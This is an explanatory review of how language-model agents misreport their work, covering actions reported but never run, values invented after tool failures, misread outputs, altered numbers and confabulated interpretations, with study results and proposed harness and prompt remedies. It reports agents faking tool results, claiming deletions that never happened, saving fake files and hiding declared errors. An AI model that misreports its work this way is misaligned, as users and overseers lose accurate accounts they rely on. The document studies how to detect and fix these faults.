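# Never-run actions, misread outputs, altered numbers and confabulated interpretation in the reports of language-model agents

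## How an agent's report is made and where it can go wrong

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a command line, a database or a simulation program, and reads what they return until it has an answer. Programmers use such agents to change and test code, and chemists use them to run calculations on molecules. The agent then writes its user a report of what it did and found, which is often the only account of the work that anyone reads.

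Those accounts are wrong fairly often. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, 69% overstated how far the work had succeeded. A report can be wrong even when the work is good. In one of their cases, an agent created four new to-do files and saved them properly, but reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14 when the correct number was 10. An agent can also fail at a task and report the failure accurately.

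### From tool call to report

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's Claude documentation, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, extracts this request, runs the operation and places the result, called the tool output, in the model's context. The context is the text the model works from when it writes next.

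Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model either requests a tool call or writes a message to the user. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, perhaps hundreds of times. The turn ends when the model writes a message instead, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

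When a developer supplies a tool, the model receives only the developer's description of it and the result of each call, according to Anthropic. If the result is a bare number, the model has to work out from the description or its training whether a low number is good. The context also has a maximum size. Bolin explains that when a session grows too long, Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter set of items that represents it. A model that writes its report after this replacement may no longer have the exact outputs in its context.

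The harness stores a trace, the ordered record of the agent's calls, the tool outputs and the model's text, including the report. It records each tool output as the tool returned it, but the model generates the report a piece at a time, like all its other text. The ordinary loop has no step that copies a figure from a tool output into the report, so the reported figure matches the tool output only if the model writes it out again correctly.

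*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of 5,851 coding sessions, shows how far a report can be from a copy of what the agent did. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. A second model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the list of actions. These omissions are not errors in themselves, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the trace. Many agents also state a plan before they act, and the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the actions it had taken. This comparison is crude. It sorts actions into six broad kinds, such as reading and writing, and looks at their order, so a report can resemble the plan without containing a false statement.

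The state of the world is distinct from both the report and the trace. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that tells a customer the flight is booked, where the test of success is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The errors defined below are all mismatches between the report and the trace, which are a separate problem from mismatches between the trace and the world.

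### The steps at which a report departs from its trace

**Calling the tool.** A never-run action is one that the report presents as done but the harness never executed. The model may not have requested the action, or it may have written a request that the harness didn't run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes a harness that gave priority to any line marked as the final answer. When a model wrote an action and a final answer in the same response, the harness took the answer and ended the episode without running the action, so the answer contained whatever result the model had expected.

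**Receiving the output.** In failed-call fabrication, a tool call runs but returns an error message, an empty result or nothing, and the agent reports a value anyway. This error falls between a never-run action and a misread output because the tool ran but returned no value to misread.

A misread output is a tool output that the agent takes to mean something it does not. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues ran a code checker called Biome and kept only the summary line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean." The summary line showed that Biome had checked the files but didn't show whether it had found any errors, and a later run found a formatting error.

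**Writing down the numbers.** An altered number differs from the recorded result it is supposed to report. If the wrong figure appears in the records for another experiment, metric or run, it is a misattributed number.

**Explaining the results.** A confabulated interpretation is an explanation or general conclusion that the agent presents as following from the results when they do not support it or even contradict it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that was investigating why an application played no sound. An intermediate assessment suggested that one audio component might be receiving no signal. The final report presented this possibility as a fact about what the component does, although no observation had identified the component as the cause.

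These definitions do not depend on intent. *MCAIR* (2026), which deals with agents that falsely report a task as complete, also treats the problem as a mismatch between report and execution, not as evidence of deliberate deception. In *MCAIR*, an agent that fills a gap from outside knowledge or by reconstruction can still count as faithful if its report clearly discloses this.

### An invented example

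In an invented example, a chemist asks an agent to compare three compounds, A, B and C, as possible binders of a protein. The agent has a docking program, which tries different ways a small molecule could sit in a pocket of the protein and scores each one. Docking scores are usually given in kilocalories per mole, and more negative values mean stronger predicted binding. *From Chemical Scaffold to Predicted Toxicity*, which docked 2,055 molecules against 44 proteins, uses this convention.

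The agent submits A and gets −9.1, then submits B and gets −7.4. It never submits C. In its report, the agent ranks B first with a score of −4.7, C second with −8.2 and A last with −9.1. It also attributes A's binding to a hydrogen bond with the protein.

| Claim in the report | Content of the trace | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| C scored −8.2 | No docking call for C | Never-run action |
| B scored −4.7 | A score of −7.4 for B | Altered number |
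| B binds more strongly than A | −9.1 for A and −7.4 for B, on a scale where more negative is stronger | Misread output |
| A owes its binding to a hydrogen bond | Scores, with no data on individual contacts | Confabulated interpretation |

The score for C has the right sign and a believable size, so a reader who has only the report has no reason to suspect it more than the score for A. If the agent had submitted C and the docking program had crashed, the report could be the same word for word, but the error would be a failed-call fabrication. Only the trace distinguishes the two cases. The person fixing the agent needs to know which one occurred, because in the second case the docking program also needs repair.

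The digits of B's score are swapped in the report. If the report had instead given −9.1, A's score, as B's, the number would have been misattributed. A checker that only searched the trace for −9.1 would have missed that error.

The wrong ranking and the wrong score for B are independent errors. An agent that thinks less negative scores are better would rank B above A even with B's correct score of −7.4 instead of −4.7. It could copy every score correctly and still tell the chemist to buy the weakest candidate.

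The hydrogen bond is the least obvious of the four, because it may be real. Docking programs like AutoDock Vina add up terms for shape, water-repelling contacts, hydrogen bonds and flexibility, and return the sum. Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill (2026) point out in *AgenticPosesRanker* that a chemist cannot tell from such a score whether a molecule ranked first because of hydrogen bonds or a large water-repelling contact area. Their docking agent has a separate tool that identifies the contacts between molecule and protein. The sentence about the hydrogen bond might have been a fair reading of such a tool's output, but the agent that wrote it had only scores, which gave it no grounds for the claim even if the bond exists.

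### Errors that lie outside the report

Suppose the agent correctly reports −9.1 for A, the chemist buys the compound, and it does not bind. The report was faithful to the docking program's output, but the program's prediction was wrong. Such errors are not unusual. Scripps Research's *AutoDock Vina Documentation* (2025) warns that accuracy varies a lot from one target to another and says that "Docking is an approximate approach." Khiari and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Vina's search found a nearly correct placement of the molecule in 93% of cases, but its scoring put that placement first in only 35–40%. For kinases, a large family of proteins that many drugs target, *Docking-Informed Machine Learning for Kinome-wide Affinity Prediction* found no useful correlation between Vina scores and measured binding strength. Comparing such a report with its trace would not reveal the error,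 because the two agree.

This report also excludes cases where an agent uses a tool for a task the tool isn't valid for. Vina's developers designed it for docking a small molecule to a protein, and the manual recommends other programs for docking two proteins to each other. An agent that docks two proteins with Vina anyway and reports the score it gets has chosen a bad method but described the result truthfully. Calls with the wrong settings are excluded for the same reason. For example, according to the manual, people used to the older AutoDock 4 often give the size of the search region in grid points of 0.375 ångström, but Vina expects ångströms.

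The wording of the report can still turn either case into a reporting error. "A has a docking score of −9.1" reports the output faithfully, even if the score itself is doubtful, but "A binds the protein" is a confabulated interpretation because it presents a prediction as a finding. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents in chemistry, advises treating such scores as signals for a decision, not as ground truth.

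### Why "hallucination" hides the differences

Most people would call every error in the docking report a hallucination, and much of the research literature uses the word as broadly. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies it to five stages of an agent's work, from reasoning to communication with other agents. Even within one stage, the term covers different kinds of error. The paper defines an execution hallucination as a claim to have completed steps that the agent did not complete, but the subtypes it lists are choosing a wrong or non-existent tool and filling in a tool's parameters wrongly. An agent can make either mistake and then report accurately what it did.

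There is some evidence against lumping errors together, though it comes from plain question answering and not from agents. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) divided confident wrong answers into those that the model gets right under some rewording of the question or change of settings, and those that it gets wrong every time. It then re-evaluated 14 published methods against hallucination. The methods meant to correct errors worked far better on the first group, a difference that an overall hallucination rate conceals. (The paper calls the second group "confabulations", which is unrelated to this report's use of "confabulated interpretation".) The study involved no tool outputs, so it does not show that errors in agents' reports behave differently from one another, but it does show that a pooled rate can hide such differences where they exist.

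The thesis to test is that the types of error in agents' reports differ in what causes them, how they are detected and what fixes them, so anyone who wants to repair an agent has to find out which type occurred. The docking example makes this plausible, at least for detection. Searching the trace for a docking call on C exposes the invented score, but finding B's swapped digits requires comparing values. Neither check would catch the ranking error, which requires knowing which way the scale runs, and checking the hydrogen bond claim requires judging what a docking score can support. Remedies seem to differ in a similar way. Stating in the tool's description that more negative is better might well correct the ranking, but C would still have a score that no program computed.

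But an invented example can be built to fit a thesis. The same model wrote all four claims by the same process, so the types of error may share one underlying fault, a tendency to write what sounds right whether or not the trace supports it. If so, a single change in training should make all of them rarer together. If a change instead removes one type and leaves the others about as common, diagnosing them separately is worthwhile.

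## Actions reported but never run

In the best-documented cases of never-run actions, the model called the tool, but the harness did not run the call. Gurram traced these cases to the parser, the part of the harness that reads the model's text and determines the next step. The parser does not explain other cases, such as when a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop even though it had no tool for running code. These two kinds of failure look the same in the model's report but have to be fixed in different places.

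### How a final answer cancels an action

Gurram ran 13 models as agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The prompts used the ReAct format, in which the model writes its reasoning and a line requesting an action, then receives the result from the harness. Once it has the results it needs, it writes a line marked as the final answer.

A language model does not wait for a result of its own accord. It goes on writing until it produces an end marker or the software cuts it off. Programmers often arrange the cut with a stop sequence, a string of characters that ends the model's turn as soon as the model writes it. Gurram's harness had no stop sequence. If a user asked for the temperature in Mumbai, the error could arise as follows:

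1. The model writes a correct request for the weather tool, with Mumbai as the city.
2. Nothing stops it there, so it goes straight on to write a final answer of, say, 31 °C.
3. The parser looks for a final answer before it looks for an action. It finds one and ends the episode.
4. The user reads that it is 31 °C in Mumbai, and the weather tool has not run.

A parser that looked for an action first could have run the tool, thrown away the early answer and shown the model the real temperature. The same model output could then have led to a true report.

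Gurram counted these cases in runs designed to test how far a mistake would spread. The software replaced one argument of the agent's first tool call with a wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. This replacement cannot have caused the missing calls, because it could happen only after the agent made a call. The nine proprietary models produced 469 traces without a tool call, and in 462 of them the model wrote an action and a final answer together.

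Of the 469 answers, 272 (58%) presented a result as if a tool had returned it, according to a second language model that graded them. Many others were harmless. For example, a model might refuse, say what it was about to do, or leave a placeholder where the temperature should go.

### How much of the rate belongs to the harness

Gurram's main figures come from a stricter rule, which flags a trace only if the agent obtained no tool output and its answer clearly asserts a tool's result. By that rule, the rate of false reports ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. All 13 models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the rates reflect the harness as much as the models. Qwen2.5-14B, the clearest example, issued tool calls in 61% of traces in the ReAct harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model sends its request in a separate structured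 field instead of typing it into the answer. With native calling, reports with no call behind them could therefore make up at most 6.5% of its traces, compared with 17% in the ReAct harness by the strict rule.

False reports depend on how often a run ends without a call and on what the model writes when that happens. The grading model's counts make it possible to separate these two factors.

| Model | Runs without a tool call | False reports in those runs | False reports in all runs |
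|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 190 of 200 | 131 (69%) | 65.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 200 | 97 (77%) | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78 of 200 | 52 (67%) | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 of 200 | 29 (24%) | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 of 200 | 28 (93%) | 14.0% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini invented results at almost the same overall rate, but for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini ended most of its runs without a call but usually did not invent a result. GPT-4.1-mini seldom missed a call, but when it did, it invented a result nearly every time. A better parser should reduce missed calls in both models, but GPT-4.1-mini would probably still report a false result when it missed one. The counts are provisional because no human has checked the grading model's labels, and 30 runs is a small sample for estimating a percentage.

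Neither model weakness nor the use of simulated tools explains the invented results well. Qwen2.5-7B made a tool call in all but one of its runs and had no false reports, while the larger Qwen2.5-14B had many. Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. The models answered confidently without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

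### Tool replies that the model writes itself

In the Mumbai example, the model skips the tool's reply and goes straight to the answer. A model can also write the reply itself. In the ReAct format, a result follows every action, so a model that keeps writing after its request may well write something that looks like a result. The invented result is then part of the context, and the final answer can follow from it correctly. Someone who reads the text afterwards will see a request, a result and a conclusion that agrees with the result.

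Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of 500 prompts that require a tool the model has not been given, such as one for reading files or querying a database. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outline of the card, reports that earlier Claude models frequently wrote a fake tool call followed by a fake result. Mythos Preview instead wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. It avoided hallucination on 84.8% of the prompts, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5.

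Anthropic chose prompts that invite the error, so these figures don't estimate how often it occurs in everyday work. Gurram's mechanism can't explain the improvement, because no tool was available and there was therefore no valid request for a parser to ignore. The improvement must come from the model. Newer or larger models didn't always do better. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and the small Haiku 4.5, at 61.8%, did better than both.

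Digital Applied (2026) summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It reports that, in a test closer to ordinary programming, the rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6% for Fable 5, a later model, and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. A summary can also be dishonest in other ways, such as leaving out a failed test, so these figures do not show how many of the dishonest summaries described work the model had never done.

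### Claims with no request behind them

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 and published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it said it had run code on its own laptop, outside the chat, and copied the numbers over. When users questioned such claims, it tended to invent more details to defend them.

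Transluce could not inspect OpenAI's training, so it offered hypotheses. The people or models that grade answers during training may be unable to check whether an action took place, so a confident false claim would earn as much reward as a true one. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward a model for admitting that it cannot solve a problem, which encourages guessing. A model that learned to use tools in training may also act as if it has them when it doesn't.

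Transluce also hypothesizes that models invent some details because their earlier reasoning is missing from the context. Models like o3 write out private reasoning before they answer, and the software discards it before the next turn. If a user then asks how the model got a number, the model no longer has the reasoning it needs to answer, and it can either admit this or make up a story. If the hypothesis is right, some of the invented detail has a cause outside the model, as in Gurram's harness, and keeping the reasoning in the context would be worth trying.

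Halstead and Westover apply the argument about graders to a related case, in which a user asks a model to follow a set procedure in its reasoning. The reward model, a model that scores answers during training, is given the answer without the reasoning, so it cannot detect whether the model followed the procedure. Other things being equal, it will score an answer higher if the answer claims to have done so. The false claim raises the score only if the answer matches the one the procedure would have given. This predicts more false claims when the model already has the answer, and o3-mini behaved that way. Given code for finding prime factors, it was more likely to claim falsely that it had followed the procedure when a comment in the code identified the input number as prime. The experiment concerns reasoning steps, not tool calls, but a grader who sees only the final report cannot tell whether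 either was carried out.

A competing explanation is that the model is improvising a human role. It learned to write from text by people, and its training as an assistant leaves a lot about the assistant unspecified, so it fills the gaps with what a person in that position would say. For example, o3 has told a user that it spent a weekend or an afternoon reading documents it had read in 36 seconds. A person given the same documents could have said this truthfully. It is hard to explain as an attempt to please, because nobody would believe it from o3 and the user would rather have the answer in 36 seconds.

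The argument is weaker for the laptop claim. A user who believes that the model ran the code has more reason to trust the number, so a grader might have rewarded the claim. Some who favour the reward explanation argue that a model trained to satisfy another model's grading criteria would also talk about its weekend. The two explanations could both be partly right, and the published conversations do not show how much each explains. (The later discussion of how errors are assigned to types covers whether either kind of claim is a lie.) Under either explanation, the harness dropped no request, so Gurram's repair to the parser would not help here.

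A model may also have the right tool and not use it. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces from three open models and found some in which the model inferred an answer when a tool was available. One task was to return two numbered lines from a long text file. A model could get those exact lines with a file-reading tool, or it could try to guess them. A guess counts as a never-run action only if the agent says or clearly implies that it looked the lines up.

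### How often users report it

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had carried out their work. The model found 6,623 passages describing a failure, in 4,367 of the posts. Of these passages, 679 (10.3%) described an agent giving a false account of what it did, which the paper calls execution misrepresentation. In one, the agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had missed one.

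The 10.3% is a share of complaints, not of users or tasks. Even if each of the 679 passages came from a different post, they would make up about 0.4% of all the posts collected. Besides never-run actions, the category includes false claims about how an agent did something or in what order.

Mittal and colleagues warn against using the Reddit shares to estimate how common a failure is. People post about what annoys them, and they can only post about what they have noticed. The user with 15 files, for example, would have had no complaint to post without checking the fifteenth. In a separate study, 73 experienced users read short scenarios and said whether each kind of failure had happened to them. The ranking of failures based on their answers did not correlate with the ranking on Reddit. The participants rated execution misrepresentation as relatively serious and relatively hard to notice,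 which suggests that Reddit complaints undercount it.

### Looking up the call in the trace

A person or a program can check for a never-run action by working out which tool call the claim implies and looking for it among the calls that the harness ran. For compound C, the claim implies a docking call, but the harness ran no such call.

An agent's answer alone is often useless as evidence that it ran a tool. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 94% of the ordinary runs (those without swapped arguments) that Gurram could verify. A crude grader that looked for words from the task description still passed 63.4% of the model's answers, because an invented answer can contain those words, as when a made-up weather report for Mumbai mentions the city.

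The lookup can also help identify the cause. If the model's text contains a request that the harness never ran, the parser is the first thing to check. If there is no request, the cause is the model or its prompt. The harness may also have run the call but received nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines that error, which is the subject of the next section. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses a broader term, "false success", for any unsupported claim that an unavailable action or task succeeded, which can cover both a test program that never started and one that crashed.

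The search has to use the harness's own record of executed calls, because a program that searches all the text in a session will also find fake results the model wrote and may accept them as real. Signed tool receipts, covered in a later section, guard against this.

Gurram's strict rule automates the lookup. It was tested against the grading model's verdicts on 734 traces without a tool call. Of the traces it flagged, 96% were false reports by those verdicts, but it found only 66% of all the false reports, or 73% if answers made up only of placeholders do not count as false. Since none of the traces contained a tool call, it missed the rest because it did not detect that the answers claimed a tool's result.

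The rule also handles only the simplest case, an agent that obtained no tool output at all. It would pass the docking agent, which submitted A and B and invented only C. Real programming sessions usually contain dozens of actions, so a useful check has to match each claim in the report to its own tool call.

Matching claims to calls has several limits:

- **Missing logs.** Gurram analysed 33,583 traces, but for 12,673 of them, including every run of an open-weight model, only the final answer and the number of steps survive. A step count can show that an agent did nothing. It cannot show which of several reported actions is missing.
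- **Partly completed work.** A claim to have updated 15 files matches a trace with 14 edits unless the checker counts them. The same user's agent had also defined a function that nothing called. In such a case the edit is in the trace, and a checker has to read the code to see that the work is unfinished.
- **Actions by another route.** Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview describes an episode in which a bug left the model without its tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. If it had reported the files as deleted, a search would find calls on the right files but no deletion. In another episode, the model was working in a web browser and used the computer's application finder to run shell commands. A search for calls to a shell tool would find none, although the commands had run.
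- **Sub-agents.** An agent may hand part of a job to a second agent, which has its own context and may have its own trace. The first agent's trace may then show only the request and the summary that came back. If the second agent ran the tests, a search of the first trace alone raises a false alarm. If it only claimed to have run them, the first agent passes on the false claim in good faith, and the error appears only in the second trace.
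- **Claims about reasoning.** A model that says it tried every factor of a number in its head has described something that leaves no tool call.

Even when a trace is complete, someone has to read it. Mittal and colleagues note that raw traces are cumbersome to inspect because they list events chronologically and leave the user to work out which event belongs to which part of the task. One participant in their user study had learned to review the changed lines of code before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary. Inspecting the result directly works well for code, but it would not work for a claim to have run a test, because a test run may leave nothing behind to inspect.

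### Remedies

Gurram proposes three changes to the harness. Any one of them should prevent much of this error, but Gurram does not measure how much each one lowers the error rate.

The first safeguard is a stop sequence after the action. The software stops the model once it has written its request, and the harness runs the tool before the model can write anything else. ReAct programs often stop at the label that introduces a tool's result, which prevents the model from writing the result itself. But a model that skips from the action to the final answer never writes that label, so the stop has to come at the end of the request. Stop sequences can also fire by accident. If a chat program stops at the label that opens the user's turn, a model explaining the program's format will be cut off when it writes that label.

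With native function calling, the model's tool request arrives in its own field, so there is no need to look for it in running text. The harness returns the output with the identifier of that request. A fake result typed into the answer is easy to spot because it has no such identifier. However, the order of events is less strict than it used to be. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 describes asynchronous tool calls, where the model can answer independent parts of a request while a tool is still running. A session can then contain a genuine tool request and a report but no output yet, so a checker needs to confirm that the output came back before the model described it.

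The third change is to reject any final answer that follows an action the harness has not run. The harness can discard the answer, run the action and let the model continue with the real output. This requires an extra query to the model, which is a small burden for a weather report. For an action that cannot be undone, such as placing an order, it may be safer to send the text back and ask the model to choose between acting and answering.

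All three changes make sure that a request leads to a call. They don't help with o3's laptop or an agent that never submits compound C, because in those cases the model made no request. Some programmers therefore add a gate, a small script in the harness that holds back a message containing words like "done" until the trace contains a call that could verify the claim. If the gate accepts any test run as verification, an agent that runs one test and reports that all of them pass would get through.

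The other option is to change the model. Anthropic lists reducing hallucinations among the training objectives for Mythos Preview, and the rise from 26.0% to 84.8% on requests for missing tools suggests that training can remove a large part of the problem. The problem remained on about 15% of those prompts, where even a perfect parser would have had nothing to run.

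## Values reported after a tool returned nothing usable

If the docking program had crashed on compound C and the agent had invented a score, searching the trace for the call would not reveal the fabrication, because the call was made. A checker has to read the tool's output and see whether it could support the reported value.

A crash may produce an error status, which makes it a signalled failure. But the program may also finish normally and write a results file with an empty score column. Nothing in that output is marked as a failure, so the agent has to work out that C has no score.

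### An experiment with unusable outputs

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* uses a benchmark of 1,024 questions about fictional internal records in 16 domains, such as banking, flights and medical results. Each question requires an exact value that only a tool can supply. The harness forces the model to call the tool, which returns output with no usable value, however often the model retries. The model cannot have learned the balance of a fictional account in training, so the right response is to report that the lookup failed.

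Suppose the tool returns the status "ok" and a balance of "#Zx!!". The benchmark sorts the possible responses into four labels:

| Label | Response to the question about the balance | Counted as dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | The service returned an unreadable value, so the model cannot give the balance | No |
| Unfaithful refusal | The model is not able to access account balances (the tool exists to do exactly that) | Yes |
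| Hedged | The balance appears to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted | No |
| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is #Zx!! | Yes |

Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the labels. The main results cover the 688 questions that fall within the tool's described capabilities. On the other 336, a model that cites the tool's limits is correct, but Gemini tended to label its response an unfaithful refusal. A human annotator checked ten of those labels and confirmed none.

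The main model under test was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a system prompt that told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. It answered dishonestly on 14.10% of the 688 questions, and all but one of those answers were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure, with 86 questions for each:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
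| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Output cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Output without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date or expired value | ok | 18.6% |
| Unreadable value | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

The 45.3% may overstate the harm, because the benchmark counts a response as fabrication even if it only repeats the unusable content, and the published rates don't separate these responses from invented values. A user who reads that the balance is "[REDACTED]" is unlikely to mistake that for a balance, but could easily believe an invented figure such as $4,182.30.

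The instruction to rely on the tool's value explains only part of the problem. Without it, the model still answered dishonestly 10.17% of the time. The rate was 24.67% under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents. An audit of nine such frameworks found no prompt with instructions for handling a tool failure.

Models seldom invent details when the tool works. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, and each tool returned a usable value that contradicted what a model would probably remember. Between 0.13% and 2.42% of responses added made-up details to the tool's output. For 18 of the 19 models, the most common error was skipping the tool call. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, called the tool but did not use the returned value in 30.43% of its responses. These results suggest that failed calls cause much of the fabrication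 in the benchmark of unusable outputs, although the comparison is loose because the two benchmarks used different models and tasks.

### Why an undeclared failure is harder

The model only has to report the failure when the status is "error", but when the status is "ok" it has to notice that the content does not answer the question and conclude that the call failed despite the status. The "ok" rows fit this explanation, since the rate was highest where the output had something in place of the value and lowest where the value was visibly missing.

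Newer models have the same difficulty. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on multi-step tasks in which one tool failed. In two of their conditions, only the first call failed, so the agent could recover by trying again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when no tool failed, 49% when the first call returned an error, and 5.75% when that call returned a well-formed result with wrong content. These figures measure task success, not honesty, but they suggest that the model rarely noticed a failure when no error was reported.

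Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times with a planned fault, using real files and databases instead of simulated tools. In one case, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750. This case is close to a misread output, since the rows were genuine and the agent took them for the whole table. Of all runs with partial data, 38.3% ended in a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent stated as fact.

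That is far above the 3.5% for truncated outputs in the table, because the outputs were truncated differently. The benchmark cut the output off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap, but half a table can look complete.

To check that the content caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail at the same point and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit denial. For DeepSeek-V4 the rate fell from 25% after partial data to 0% after a denial, but for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 37% to 33%. The grading counts every wrong answer as a fabrication, so some of the 16.0% may be ordinary mistakes made while trying a workaround.

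### Declared failures that agents leave out

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much larger exception to the 0.0%. They gave 11 models questions about an attached file and disabled the tools for reading it. The tools returned explicit errors, such as a denied permission or a missing software module. On average, the agents answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of tasks. GPT-4.1 did so least often (27.5%) and Kimi-K2 most often (97.5%).

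In another task, the agent had to download and analyse a document that did not exist. Agents failed to report the missing download in 60.7% of runs. In 45.0% of runs, they wrote and saved a fake document without disclosing that it was synthetic. GPT-5 never did this, although it often wrote a substitute file and labelled it as one. A fake file also makes checking harder, because if the agent later reads it with a working tool, the invented figures appear in genuine tool output.

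The agent's system prompt probably doesn't explain the gap between 62.5% and 0.0%. Guo and colleagues used the default prompt of a framework called smolagents, and *Fabrication After Tool Failure* also found no dishonest answers after a signalled failure with a smolagents prompt. The tasks differed more. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which leaves no obvious place to report a problem. When they removed this requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2. Their agents could also search the web or guess from general knowledge. The errors came back as ordinary text, which Guo and colleagues suggest agents may treat as minor glitches. The two studies also used different models, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

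More recent models still differ widely. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GPT-6 Astra produced few misleading reports in their tests. Claude Opus 5 produced none in the runs where the judge reached a verdict.

One of their cases fits Transluce's hypothesis that training can reward false claims. The user asked the agents to forward a return-label email to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another created a text file with the original filename, emailed it and said it had sent the printable label. The second agent's run scored higher on task completion.

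### Invented reasons for giving no value

An agent that doesn't make up a missing value can still mislead the user about why it is missing. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested four older models with 12 simulated business tools that returned a success status but empty or broken data. Under a neutral prompt, 1 of 396 responses (0.25%) invented a restriction to explain the missing data. When Singh added a standard instruction to prioritise privacy and not share confidential information, 15 of 380 responses (3.95%) did so, nine of them about medical records.

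The tool had returned no record to protect, though a model with that instruction might reasonably regard a medical record as confidential. The refusal hides a fault that someone needs to repair, because an operator who reads it will think the privacy rule is working.

Singh also reports a fabrication rate of 56.6%, which is not comparable with the 14.10%. The 56.6% includes responses such as saying that no profile data is available for a user, which almost accurately describes an empty output.

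### Failures on live services and false success

Simulated tools can show how a model reacts to unsignalled failures, but not whether real services produce them. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately altered requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. One people-search service found 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president". Both responses had a success status, although the service had not recognised the second term.

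They then gave 12 models ordinary questions, chosen because they tended to trigger such failures. In 41% of the 94 sessions that ended with zero records, the model falsely stated that no such people or companies existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. One model answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" after the tool had returned nothing. The models tried another search term in only 11 sessions, and none of those attempts worked. Because of how the questions were chosen, the percentages do not estimate everyday rates. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, whose platform they used to reach the services.

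False success is a broader category that also includes never-run actions. Researchers can measure it by comparing an agent's claim of completion with the state of the system. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service tasks and classified 616 (36%) as false successes. The share was 45% for airline tasks, 47% for retail tasks and 3% for telecom tasks. The simulated customer could check the result in the telecom tasks, but those tasks differed in other ways too.

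Language-model judges were poor at spotting false success from conversation transcripts. Advani compared them with a simple classifier based on word patterns. When each could flag 10% of the conversations for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. Half of the conversations the classifier flagged were false alarms, so it is useful only for choosing what to review.

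### Remedies

The most effective prompt change in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* requires the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before its answer. The instruction tells the model to choose FAILED if the tool did not return a usable value, and lists examples such as an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text. With this addition, dishonest answers fell from 97 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%).

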